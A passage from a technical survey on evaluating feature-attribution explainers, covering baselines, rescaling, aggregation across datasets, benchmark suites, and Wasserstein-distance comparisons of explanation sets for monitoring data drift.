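The handling of signs and ties can still change a ranking. With scores of (3, −5, 1), a deletion test removes feature 1 first if it ranks by value, but feature 2 first if it ranks by magnitude. Some explainers, such as the average of squared gradients, return unsigned scores, so a fair comparison with them has to use magnitudes for every method. Sparse explanations give many features a score of exactly zero, and the order of those features depends on the sorting routine. The evaluator can break these ties at random several times and average the results.

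### Comparing with a random explanation

None of this removes the differences between models. A common remedy is to score a random ranking of the features on the same model and input, and subtract that from the explainer's score. In the example, a ranking that puts feature 1 first scores 4 on insertion, and one that puts feature 2 first scores 2.5. A random ranking is equally likely to be either, so it scores 3.25 on average, and an explainer that puts feature 1 first scores 0.75 after the subtraction.

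Subtracting the chance score sets chance level to zero and keeps the metric's units. It does not correct for spread, so a score 0.75 above chance may be close to the maximum on one model and a small part of the range on another. A single random ranking is also a poor estimate of chance, because here it would give a difference of either 0 or 1.5 instead of 0.75.

With images, a random ranking may be an unfair baseline. It scatters the removed pixels across the picture, while an explainer that highlights broad regions removes them in blocks. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that isolated missing pixels disturb a classifier in a way that is separate from the loss of any information they carried. One fairer baseline is the explainer's own heatmap shifted to a random position, which keeps the shape of the removed region and changes only its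 location.

### Comparing with the inverted explanation

Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, replace the random ranking with the explanation turned upside down. The most important feature gets the lowest score, the second most important gets the second lowest, and so on. If q is any metric on which higher is better, the *quality gap estimate* is

QGE(e) = q(e) − q(inverted e)

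In the example, the inverse of (4, 0) is (0, 4), so QGE is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. Computing it takes only two evaluations and no random draw.

Ideally, QGE should preserve the metric's ordering of explanations. To test this, Eiras-Franco and colleagues used two tabular datasets with few enough features to score every possible feature ranking. One had 10 features (3,628,800 rankings) and the other had 9 (362,880 rankings). On the 10-feature dataset, QGE kept 85% of pairs of explanations in their original order, a Kendall correlation of 0.70. Subtracting the average score of random rankings did equally well only when it used more than six random rankings per explanation.

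They then sampled 10,000 random explanations for each of 25 inputs from larger image and text datasets. QGE's Kendall correlation with the original metric was 0.05 to 0.21 higher than that of a single random comparison. The gain fell to 0.016 to 0.040 when they scored single pixels of large photographs instead of patches. The gain was below 0.01 for faithfulness correlation, a metric whose results are unstable from run to run.

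The size of QGE's advantage over a random baseline depends on whether the explanations share the same random draws. Subtracting the same number from every score preserves their order, so a random baseline can change the order only if each explanation gets its own draw. Separate draws are unnecessary when comparing six explainers on one input. Scoring the six explanations and six shared random rankings takes 12 evaluations, the same number as QGE, and keeps the original order.

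An explanation with a QGE of zero can also be better than average, because QGE measures the contrast between the top and the bottom of a ranking and ignores how good both of them are. Inverting a ranking twice returns the original, so inverting it once flips the sign of its QGE, and the average QGE over all rankings is zero. For example, if a model returns 1 when feature 1 or feature 3 is present and ignores feature 2, the ranking 1, 2, 3 and its reverse both have an insertion score of 1, the highest possible. The ranking's QGE is therefore 0, even though the average insertion score over all six rankings is only 0.89.

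### Rescaling by the best and worst possible scores

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop in a model's output as the evaluator removes features in order of importance. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the upper and lower limits of AOPC depend on the model's internal workings, so comparing raw scores between models is misleading.

Two small models show how strong this effect can be. Both have four features, all switched on at the start. The first outputs 1 only when all four are on, so removing any one lowers the output to 0, and every ranking gets an AOPC of 1. The second outputs 1 when at least one is on, so the output falls to 0 only when the last feature is removed, and every ranking gets 0.25. A random explainer would therefore seem to work four times as well on the first model.

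The remedy is to find the worst and best scores that any ranking could get on the same model and input, and to report how far between them the explanation lies:

rescaled score = (score − worst) / (best − worst)

Suppose an explainer scores 0.20 on model A and 0.60 on model B, on a metric where higher is better.

| Model | Raw score | Worst possible | Best possible | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
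| A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The explainer does better on A than on B after rescaling, although its raw score on B is three times as high. It covers three-quarters of the distance from the worst ranking's score to the best on A, but less than half on B, where even the worst ranking scores 0.40. A rescaled score of 0.40 is not necessarily below chance. Random rankings may not average 0.50 on the rescaled range, so it helps to rescale their average too.

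For a single input, this rescaling keeps the order of the explanations but discards the size of the effect. An explanation can get a perfect 1 on an input where the scores of the best and worst rankings differ by only 0.001. In the two tiny models, the two scores are equal, so the formula divides by zero.

Rescaling each input separately can also change which explainer scores best on average. Suppose scores on one input run from 0 to 1, and explainer X gets 0.5 and Y gets 0.6. On another input, scores run from 0 to 0.1, and X gets 0.09 and Y gets 0.02. The raw averages are 0.295 for X and 0.31 for Y. After rescaling, they are 0.7 for X and 0.4 for Y, because the second input now counts as much as the first, even though the choice of ranking can change its raw score by at most 0.1.

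Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. Ten features can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways but have only 1,024 subsets, and running the model once on each subset is enough to find the best and worst rankings. Each additional feature doubles the number of runs, so a 44-word news article would need about 18 trillion. Longer inputs require an approximate search, which may miss the true limits, and *Normalized AOPC* calls for faster metrics.

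### Controlling how much of the input remains

Some metrics use the size of the scores to decide how much of the input to remove, so an explainer's scale affects the test. Soft-NS and Soft-NC, versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness for language models, blank words at random. If a word scores 0.8, Soft-NS keeps it with probability 0.8 and Soft-NC blanks it with probability 0.8. The expected number of words kept in Soft-NS is therefore the sum of the scores, so an explainer that gives every word a high score leaves most of the text in place. Both metrics compare the resulting change in the model's next-word probabilities with the change from blanking every word. Soft-NS rises when the probabilities change less and Soft-NC rises when they change more, so higher is better on both.

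In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) measured the consequences for the language model Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews. Their comparison included their own explainer, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention.

| Explainer | Expected number of words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing (blanks each word's internal representation) | 8 | 0.032 |
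| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Input gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every explainer except Grad-ELLM, which kept more words than any other real explainer.

Their correction raises all of an explanation's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Suppose one explainer gives four words the scores (0.64, 0.16, 0.16, 0.04) and another gives them (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The first keeps 1 word on average and the second keeps 1.8. With π = 0.45, the first explainer needs α = 0.5, which takes the square root of each score, and the second needs α = 1. Both explainers then have the same scores and get the same results.

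The correction keeps the order of the words but discards, as far as raising scores to a power can, how sharply the explainer separated them. It works poorly on sparse explanations because a score of 0 stays at 0 under any positive power. An explanation that gives half of its words 0 therefore cannot reach a target above 0.5.

Huang and Chan varied π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws per input at each step, and took the area under the resulting curve. They tested eight explainers and random scores on two language models and five datasets. On the film reviews, random scores now came last on sufficiency for both models. Equal retention removed one unfair advantage, but on comprehensiveness, averaged over the datasets, random scores still beat three of the eight explainers on one model and two on the other. Most explainers beat random scores only when π was above 0.5.

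### Averaging over inputs, models and metrics

When scores are averaged over datasets, the dataset with the largest scores can determine which explainer comes first. For one of the two language models, Grad-ELLM had the best mean comprehensiveness, 0.919 against 0.887 for the runner-up, DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards through the network. But BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, had scores between 1.6 and 2.4, while the other four datasets had scores between 0.3 and 0.8. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM falls to fourth place with a mean of 0.55, and Value Zeroing leads with 0.57. Ranking the explainers within each dataset and averaging the ranks puts Grad-ELLM first with or without BoolQ.

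Average ranks are less sensitive to scale, but they ignore how far apart the scores are, and they can depend on which other explainers are included. Suppose X beats Y on three datasets and Y beats X on two. X has the better average rank, 1.4 against 1.6. If an explainer Z is added that comes last on the first three datasets and between Y and X on the other two, the average ranks become 1.8 for X and 1.6 for Y. Y now ranks ahead of X, although the scores of X and Y haven't changed.

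Counting how often one explainer beats another avoids the need for a common scale. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) treats each combination of dataset, model and evaluation protocol as one test case, ranks the explainers in each, and estimates the probability that one explainer outperforms another. Its results cover only 12 test cases. If explainer X beats explainer Y in 8 of them, the estimated probability is 67%, but X would win at least 8 about 19% of the time even if the two were equally good. Test cases that share a dataset or a model are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

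Uncertainty from the choice of inputs is easier to handle because every explainer is scored on the same inputs. Easy inputs raise both explainers' scores, so subtracting one score from the other on each input removes much of this shared variation. Suppose X averages 0.52 and Y averages 0.50 over 100 inputs, and each explainer's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. Each mean has a standard error of 0.02, which is as large as the gap between them. But if the per-input differences have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the mean difference has a standard error of 0.005, and the gap is four times that.

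*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) recommends a procedure based on such paired comparisons. The evaluator starts with a pilot study of many metrics on a few images and compares each explainer with a baseline. The evaluator then compares a small number of good explainers with each other in detail, using the Wilcoxon test, which works on the ranks of the paired differences.

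Testing on more inputs reduces only some kinds of error. LIME, KernelSHAP and faithfulness correlation all draw random samples, so the evaluator has to repeat them with different random seeds. Retraining the model may also change the scores. An evaluator who runs a thousand images through one trained network has still sampled only one network, which matters if the claim is about that kind of network in general.

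When many pairs of explainers are tested, some differences can look significant by chance. Six explainers form 15 pairs. If none of them differed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 54%. Comparing the same pairs on five metrics would take 75 tests and produce about four false positives on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0033 for 15 pairs.

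### Choosing settings that produce a winner

The effect of a replacement value on a metric can depend on patch size. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) tested eight ways of colouring covered segments of an image, and recorded how far the classifier's top probability moved as more segments were covered. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less information than filling them all with any single colour. The average colour hid even less when the image was divided into more segments, because small segments are nearly uniform to begin with.

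An evaluator who wants a particular explainer to win can choose the metric's settings to favor it. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) treats this as an attack on the evaluation, in which someone makes innocent-looking changes to the settings until the outcome changes. It reports large changes in outcomes across several datasets, explainers and models. Four patch sizes, four replacement values and three step sizes give 48 versions of the deletion metric. If explainer X wins under 30 of them and Y under 18, the evaluator can publish either as the winner and still describe the settings accurately.

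Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the explainers across many settings instead of one. A reader would then see the split of 30 to 18. The list of settings can be biased, so the evaluator should choose the settings before seeing any results.

Varying settings within a reasonable range may do less damage than deliberately searching for the worst case. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), which introduced the LATEC benchmark, varied the settings for its five top-ranked explainers and found their performance robust. This doesn't contradict an attack that looks for the worst case on one metric, because the check used sensible settings and a benchmark that combines many metrics.

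### What benchmark suites combine

Benchmark suites package many metrics so that evaluators don't have to implement each one. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 publications with relevant metrics and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. The table uses their counts for four well-known suites.

| Suite | What it combines | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Quantus | 27 metrics, including faithfulness, robustness, complexity and overlap with a marked region | separate scores |
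| OpenXAI | 11 metrics of faithfulness and stability | separate scores |
| LATEC | 20 metrics of faithfulness, robustness and complexity, for images and 3D data | rankings |
| Compare-xAI | 22 tests with an expected pattern, such as equal importance for two symmetric features | one overall score, with details |

Any overall ranking depends on the weight given to each category of metric. Nine of the 27 Quantus metrics measure faithfulness and three measure complexity, so a plain average over all of them would give faithfulness three times the weight of complexity.

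Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2022), in *Compare-xAI*, average test scores within each of five categories and then across the categories. A test in a small category therefore counts for more than one in a large category. They ran more than 16 explainers once each with default settings, without a fixed random seed or error bars, to imitate an ordinary user. They argue that averaging over many tests makes the benchmark stable, but averaging reduces noise without measuring it.

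Half of the explainers had overall scores between 0.70 and 0.85. But an explainer's best and worst category scores differed by 72 percentage points on average, so explainers with similar totals can have very different weaknesses. Each explainer was also eligible for only about 12 tests on average, so two totals may come from different sets of tests.

The four suites use different data, explainers and metrics, so their rankings cannot be compared directly. The nearest evidence is agreement within a single study, and that agreement is weak. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* found that most metrics ranked explainers inconsistently and that correlations between metrics were low. It advises evaluators to measure performance on their own use case instead of relying on a general benchmark.

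### Three explainers on 32 tables

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) used Quantus to compare LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion (called Feature Ablation in the paper) on 32 datasets. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees on each dataset. Where possible, they took five inputs per class that all three models classified correctly and five that all three got wrong. They grouped the results into ten bands by the model's F1 score, a measure of how well it classifies.

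One metric, faithfulness estimate, correlates each feature's score with the change in output when the evaluator removes that feature. On correctly classified inputs, occlusion averaged between 0.81 and 0.94 across the bands, KernelSHAP between 0.28 and 0.57, and LIME between −0.08 and 0.28. Pereira and colleagues suggest that occlusion scored so high because it removes features much as the metric does. On selectivity, a form of deletion, the three explainers' averages were within about 0.04 of each other in every band.

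The complexity scores are not on the same scale for every dataset. The metric is the entropy of the shares of importance, which runs from 0 to the natural logarithm of the number of features. The datasets had between 4 and 1,776 features, so the maximum ranged from 1.39 to 7.48. An explanation that spreads its importance evenly over 5 of 1,776 features scores 1.61, which is more than any explanation of a four-feature dataset can score. Complexity had a correlation of 0.71 with the number of features, at least partly because of this difference in scale. Dividing each score by the maximum for its dataset would put them all on a range from 0 to 1.

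The robustness results show why a median should be reported alongside the mean. Max sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation under small changes to the input. For occlusion on misclassified inputs, it averaged 12.8 in the 80–85% band, where the highest value was 72.6, but less than 1 in the bands on either side. For LIME on correctly classified inputs, mean max sensitivity is lower than mean average sensitivity in three bands, for example 0.344 against 0.374 in the top band. A maximum cannot be below the average of the same numbers, so the two metrics must have been computed with different random draws or with some other setting changed.

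Pereira and colleagues conclude that explanation quality depends more on the complexity of the dataset than on the accuracy of the model. Their results show that quality is only weakly related to accuracy, but the effect of the datasets is hard to separate from the effect of the metrics' scales.

### A reporting checklist

Readers can only spot such problems if the study reports its choices. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions, and present it as a proposal rather than an agreed standard:

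1. the model, how it was trained, and the exact output explained
2. what counts as a feature, and any normalizing, clipping or smoothing of the scores
3. the baseline or reference distribution
4. what it means for a feature to be absent
5. the path or sampling scheme
6. which mathematical guarantees the explainer satisfies
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the approximation error
8. whether the explanation changes when the model's parameters or the training labels are randomized
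9. at least one metric of faithfulness and one of stability
10. known failures that could apply

One of the two filled-in examples, a short paragraph, covers SHAP on a model that predicts loan defaults from 14 columns of data. It warns that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. For faithfulness, it reports an infidelity of 0.012 and the amount of noise. A reader cannot tell whether 0.012 is good, because the example gives neither the variance of the model's output nor the infidelity of a random explanation. A study that compares explainers should add one of those reference points to item 9, along with the uncertainty over inputs and every metric setting it tried.

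Sarpong and Commey also give a procedure for two explainers that disagree. The evaluator first checks that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compares their baselines and how they treat absent features, and finally measures each method's approximation error against a run with more samples. The disagreement counts as substantive only if none of these checks explains it. Integrated Gradients and SHAP disagree substantively on max(x₁, x₂) at (4, 1), because they explain the same output with the same two features and the same baseline of zeros, and both results are exact.

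## Comparing sets of explanations with optimal transport

The metrics in the previous sections score explanations one at a time and average the results. An evaluator may also want to compare whole sets of explanations, such as those from two explainers on the same data, or from one explainer on last year's loan applicants and this year's. Different sets can have the same average explanation, as the gradients of the two-group model and f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 do, so comparing only the averages can miss differences between them.

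The *explanation distribution* is the collection of explanations an explainer produces over a dataset, treated as a probability distribution. With N inputs, each explanation has weight 1/N. This distribution keeps the information that an average loses. For the two-group model, the input gradient puts half of the weight on (1, 0) and half on (0, 1), while a global explainer such as SAGE puts all of it on one point, (0.5, 0.5) after normalizing.

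### The least cost of moving one distribution onto another

The *Wasserstein distance* is the least average cost of moving one distribution onto another. A *transport plan* lists how much weight to move from each point of the first distribution to each point of the second. The *ground distance* d is the distance between two single points, and it sets the price of moving weight between them. The p-Wasserstein distance is

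W_p(P, Q) = [ min over plans π of Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ × d(xᵢ, yⱼ)ᵖ ]^(1/p)

where πᵢⱼ is the weight that the plan moves from xᵢ to yⱼ. The plan has to use up all the weight at each xᵢ and deliver exactly the right weight to each yⱼ. The result is in the units of the ground distance. The user chooses p, usually 1 or 2, and a higher p makes long moves more expensive.

Turning the gradient's distribution into SAGE's requires moving all the weight on (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5). Each move has length √0.5, so the distance is 0.71 for any p.

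If explanations have only one feature, sorting both sets and matching them in order gives an optimal plan. Suppose one explainer gives four inputs the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. The sorted plan moves each score by 0.1, so W₁ = 0.1. Another plan leaves 0.2 and 0.8 where they are and moves 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.9 to 0.7. Its average distance is also 0.1, so the two plans tie when p = 1. When p = 2, the root-mean-square distance is √(0.08/4) ≈ 0.14 for this plan and 0.1 for the sorted plan.

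### Measures that ignore distance

Entropy and f-divergences are older ways to describe or compare distributions, and neither depends on how far apart the points are. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its weight. An f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence or total variation, compares the weights that two distributions place on each point.

Suppose explainer A returns (1, 0) for every input, B returns (0.99, 0.01) and C returns (0, 1). A is almost the same as B and the opposite of C. But A shares no point with B or C, so in both cases the total variation distance is at its maximum of 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. The Wasserstein distance is 0.014 between A and B and 1.41 between A and C. Entropy also ignores how far apart the points are. It is ln 2 = 0.69 for a distribution split equally between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and also for one split equally between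 (0.50, 0.50) and (0.51, 0.49).

Hill and colleagues demonstrate this with a synthetic set of one-feature explanations in two clusters, centred at −12 and 3. Taking absolute values moves the first cluster to 12, which reduces the gap between the centres from 15 to 9. The entropy stayed at 2.09 and the total variation from a uniform distribution at 0.71, while their own Wasserstein-based score rose from 0.43 to 0.60. In their table, the KL divergence also falls from 29.4 to 10.0 when they reflect the explanations around zero. That must be a numerical error, because the uniform distribution was symmetric around zero and a reflection can't change any f-divergence from it.

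They describe the weakness as invariance to "feature permutation", which is misleading because their proof permutes the explanations, assigning the same weights to different points. Swapping features 1 and 2 throughout a dataset leaves every Euclidean distance between explanations unchanged.

### Moving importance and moving explanations

Researchers apply the Wasserstein distance to explanations in two ways that are easy to confuse.

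| | Within one explanation | Between sets of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | importance | whole explanations |
| Where it moves | from pixel to pixel | from one point in the space of explanations to another |
| Ground distance | distance between two pixels | distance between two explanations |
| What it compares | two heat maps | two explainers or two datasets |

The within-explanation version is often called the *earth mover's distance*. Take an image of four pixels in a row and three heat maps, (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Under this distance, the first heat map is one pixel from the second and three pixels from the third. If an evaluator instead treats each heat map as a single point and uses the Euclidean distance, the first is 1.41 from both.

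The within-explanation version needs positive scores with equal totals, so the evaluator has to remove the signs and normalize. It also needs a meaningful distance between features. Pixels and words have positions, but there is no natural distance between an applicant's age and income.

Some benchmarks use optimal transport to compare a heat map with a known correct region. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) does this with both maps scaled to the same total. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, trained five image classifiers on different parts of a dataset and considered optimal transport for measuring how much the explanation of the same image changed from one classifier to another. Their candidate measures were the 1-Wasserstein distance, rank correlation, the L1 and L2 norms, an overlap score (Dice) and a measure of image similarity (SSIM).

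They ran two checks. In the first, a spot of importance moved across a 32 × 32 image in 100 steps, and the distance from the starting map had to grow. In the second, they added noise to an image at increasing levels, 50 times at each level, and the distance again had to grow. All six candidates passed both, so the checks gave no reason to prefer one. The first check is probably too easy. As the four-pixel example shows, the L2 norm stops growing once two spots no longer overlap, so it can pass only if the spots overlap or if a plateau counts as growth.

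Fel and colleagues rejected the Wasserstein distance because it took too much computation, and instead chose one minus the absolute value of the Spearman rank correlation. A flaw in this choice is that two heat maps that rank the pixels in exactly opposite orders have a distance of zero, because their correlation is −1.

They also decided against a Wasserstein distance for a second task, checking that explanations differ more when two classifiers disagree about an image than when both are right. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of differences doesn't show which set has the larger values. If the differences are 0.1 and 0.2 when both classifiers are right and 0.8 and 0.9 when they disagree, the distance is 0.7. It is also 0.7 if the two sets are swapped, which would be a bad result because the explanations would differ less when the classifiers disagree.

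### Detecting a change in the data

Comparing sets of explanations is useful for monitoring a model after deployment, when the correct labels for new inputs are often missing. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) defines the term in its title as the statistical distance between a model's explanations on its training data and on new data.

One of their examples shows why checking only a model's outputs may miss a change in the data. The model is f(x) = x₁ + x₂. In the training data, feature 1 is uniform between 0 and 1 and feature 2 is uniform between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two ranges are swapped. The outputs have the same distribution in both cases, so a monitor that only checks outputs misses the change. But each SHAP score is the feature's value minus its training mean, so both scores run from −0.5 to 0.5 in training. In the new data, feature 1's score runs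 from 0.5 to 1.5 and feature 2's from −1.5 to −0.5. The whole explanation distribution has moved by (1, −1), a Wasserstein distance of 1.41.

Monitoring the inputs can also fail. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on the product of two independent features, then raised the correlation between the features to 0.2. With 50,000 samples, tests on each feature separately found no change, while the same tests on the SHAP scores found a highly significant change. In another experiment, they shifted a feature unrelated to the target, and the explanations did not change. This is the right result for someone who only wants to detect changes that affect the model.

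Their detector trains a linear classifier, rather than using optimal transport, to tell old explanations from new ones. It measures the classifier's success by the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random new explanation above a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell them apart. The AUC is easy to read because it has the same scale for every dataset, but it reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the two sets are fully separable. In the example with swapped ranges it is already 1, so moving the explanations ten times as far would not raise it.

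A linear detector can also miss a large change. Suppose the old explanations are split equally between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every new one is (0.5, 0.5). Any linear score puts the new explanations halfway between the two old groups, so the AUC is exactly 0.5, although the Wasserstein distance is 0.71.

*VeriX-Anon* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance to check whether a cloud company anonymised a client's personal records with the agreed algorithm. The client compares the distribution of SHAP values before and after anonymisation, and a distance above a threshold suggests that the company used an algorithm that was cheaper to run. Only this check, of those in the framework, caught a simulated company that grouped records at random but returned a valid cryptographic hash, and it did so on six of seven datasets. On the seventh, which had many features, honest anonymisation changed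 the SHAP values more than the random grouping did.

A Wasserstein distance is therefore large only relative to a reference point. The full framework was correct in 25 of 28 scenarios with one fixed threshold, and in 27 after Daga and Ramu calibrated the threshold for each dataset.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reports that explanation shift detected changes in the inputs better than the best baseline methods, but leaves its use on images and text as an open question. In *FMMO* (2026), a random forest's top five features and their average SHAP values stayed the same under an input drift that another detector caught. The paper suggests that attributions may not respond to changes that do not affect the model's predictive behaviour. Another possible reason is averaging, which can hide a change that a distance between the full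 distributions would show.

Comparing the scores one feature at a time takes little compute, because each comparison only requires sorting, but it has a similar weakness. Suppose an explainer's explanations change from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 1) and (0, 0). Each feature still scores 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the other half, so both one-feature distances are zero, even though the distance between the full distributions is 1.

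After finding a change, the evaluator's next step is to locate it. Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, attribute a Wasserstein distance to features or subgroups of the data, using a method they developed for comparing data distributions. For W₂ with the Euclidean distance, the evaluator can also calculate each feature's contribution directly, because the squared length of each move is a sum over features. In the example with swapped ranges, the squared W₂ distance is 2, and each feature contributes 1.

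### Choosing the ground distance

The ground distance determines which differences between explanations count. Hill and colleagues suggest the Euclidean distance for attributions, the Hamming distance for rationales, and the Kendall tau distance when only the ranking matters. The Hamming distance is the number of features that appear in only one of the two rationales. The Kendall tau distance is the number of feature pairs that two explanations rank in opposite orders.

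The table compares four explanations with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). For the Hamming distance, each explanation becomes a rationale that marks only its top feature.

| Explanation | Euclidean | Kendall tau | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.28 | 1 | 2 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.28 | 1 | 0 |
| (6, 3, 1) | 6.10 | 0 | 0 |

The Euclidean distance ignores order. The second and third explanations are equally far away, although only the second has a new top feature. It is also sensitive to scale, so (6, 3, 1) is by far the most distant explanation even though its proportions are the same.

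The Kendall tau distance ignores the size of the scores. It treats (0.9, 0.1) and (0.51, 0.49) as identical, so the Wasserstein distance between an explainer that always returned the first and one that always returned the second would be zero. It also gives the bottom of a ranking as much weight as the top. In a heat map of 784 pixels, moving the most important pixel to last place reverses 783 pairs, while reversing the order of 100 pixels with scores close to zero, which no reader would notice, reverses 4,950.

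The Hamming distance depends only on which features are marked, and it is affected by how many are marked. Two rationales with no words in common have a distance of 2 if each has one word and 10 if each has five.

None of these distances accounts for how features relate to each other, so moving importance to a neighbouring pixel changes the distance as much as moving it across the image. An evaluator can fix this by using the earth mover's distance between heat maps as the ground distance between explanations, but this takes a lot of computation. Comparing 1,000 explanations with 1,000 others would mean solving a million small transport problems before the main one.

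### Computing the distance

The exact calculation is a *linear programme*, a problem in which both the cost and the constraints are linear:

1. Compute the ground distance between every explanation in the first set and every explanation in the second, and raise it to the power p.
2. Find the plan with the lowest total cost, such that no weight is negative and every explanation sends or receives exactly its own weight.
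3. Take the p-th root of that cost.

With 1,000 explanations in each set, the plan has a million unknowns and 2,000 constraints. With 10,000 in each set, it has 100 million unknowns, and the table of distances alone takes about 800 megabytes. Solving time grows roughly with the cube of the number of explanations.

*Entropic regularisation* replaces this with an easier problem. It adds a term to the cost that favours plans which spread the weight over many routes:

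min over plans π of Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ + λ Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ log πᵢⱼ

D is the table from step 1, and λ sets the strength of the regularisation. To solve the problem, the Sinkhorn algorithm starts from a table with entries exp(−Dᵢⱼ/λ). It rescales the rows so that each sends the right weight, then the columns so that each receives the right weight, and repeats until both conditions hold.

The spreading makes the cost too high. For example, two identical sets, each with half its weight at 0 and half at 1, have a true distance of zero. With λ = 1, the Sinkhorn plan still moves 27% of the weight to the other point, for a transport cost of 0.27. With λ = 0.1, the cost falls to 0.00005, but a small λ requires more iterations and can cause numerical problems. A common correction subtracts half of each set's regularised cost of moving onto itself, which makes the result for identical sets zero.

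Users should also check whether their software returns the transport cost alone or the whole minimum, including the added term. Hill and colleagues define the Sinkhorn distance as the whole minimum. In this example with λ = 1, that would be −1.01, which can't be a distance, while the transport cost alone is 0.27.

The *sliced Wasserstein distance* avoids the large table altogether. The evaluator draws a random direction, projects every explanation onto it, and computes the one-dimensional distance by sorting. After repeating this for many directions, the evaluator averages the results:

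SW_p(P, Q) = [ average over directions θ of W_p(θ·P, θ·Q)ᵖ ]^(1/p)

where θ·P is the distribution of P's explanations after projection onto θ. Sorting is fast, so this works for large sets. It suits the Euclidean distance, but there is no obvious way to project a ranking onto a direction, so it doesn't fit the Kendall tau distance.

Sliced distances are smaller than exact ones. If every explanation moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the exact distance is 1.41. Projecting onto a random direction in two dimensions keeps half of the squared length on average, so SW₂ is 1. With d features, SW₂ is at most W₂/√d. For a heat map of 784 pixels, √d is 28, so a shift with an exact distance of 14 has a sliced distance of 0.5. Sliced distances are therefore not comparable with exact ones, or with each other when the datasets have different numbers of features.

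The Python Optimal Transport library, which both Hill and colleagues and Clark and colleagues use, can compute these distances. Hill and colleagues found that producing the explanations, rather than computing the distances, was the main bottleneck for their score.

### Sampling error

An evaluator has only samples of explanations, and the distance between two samples differs from the distance between the distributions they came from. Hill and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected error of their score. The bound shrinks as the sample size N grows, but one of its terms shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of features.

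For N = 1,000, this factor is 0.18 with 4 features and 0.50 with 10. With 784 features, as in a small image of 28 × 28 pixels, it is 0.99, so a thousand explanations reduce this term by less than 1% compared with a single explanation. Halving it would take 2⁷⁸⁴ explanations, a number with 237 digits. The theorem shows that the estimate approaches the correct value as the number of explanations grows, but it gives almost no information about the estimate's accuracy for images.

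The actual error can be much smaller than the bound. Suppose an explainer returns only two explanations, as the input gradient does on the two-group model, and a sample of 1,000 inputs contains 513 from the first group and 487 from the second. Correcting the imbalance means moving 1.3% of the weight a distance of 1.41, so W₁ is off by 0.018. Adding features that always score zero would not change this. The choice of p matters more here, since W₂ is off by √(0.013 × 2) = 0.16 for the same sample, about nine times as much.

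When explanations vary in every feature, the error can be as bad as the bound suggests. Suppose the scores of all 784 pixels are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. Two random explanations are about 40 apart, and even the nearest of 1,000 others is typically more than 35 away. Two samples of 1,000 explanations from this distribution therefore have an exact Wasserstein distance of more than 35, although the true distance is zero.

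Slicing reduces the problem because it compares distributions only in one dimension. If the projected scores lie within a range of width R, the expected W₁ between a sample and its source is at most R/(2√N), whatever the number of features. For N = 1,000, that is 1.6% of the range. Choosing the directions at random adds another error. For a pure shift in many dimensions, SW₂ with 100 directions is typically off by about 7%. Using the same directions for every explainer removes some of this noise from the comparison.

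With any of these methods, the evaluator can measure the noise directly, for example by splitting one explainer's explanations into two random halves and computing the distance between them. The evaluator then computes the distance between two explainers, using samples the same size as those halves. If this distance is not clearly larger than the distance between the halves, the data give no evidence that the explanation distributions differ.

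### When two explainers swap their answers

Even an exact distance with unlimited data can miss differences between explainers, because the explanation distribution doesn't record which explanation belongs to which input. In the two-group example, suppose explainer A returns (1, 0) for the first group and (0, 1) for the second, as the input gradient does, while explainer B returns (0, 1) for the first and (1, 0) for the second.

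| | First group | Second group | Explanation distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | half (1, 0), half (0, 1) |
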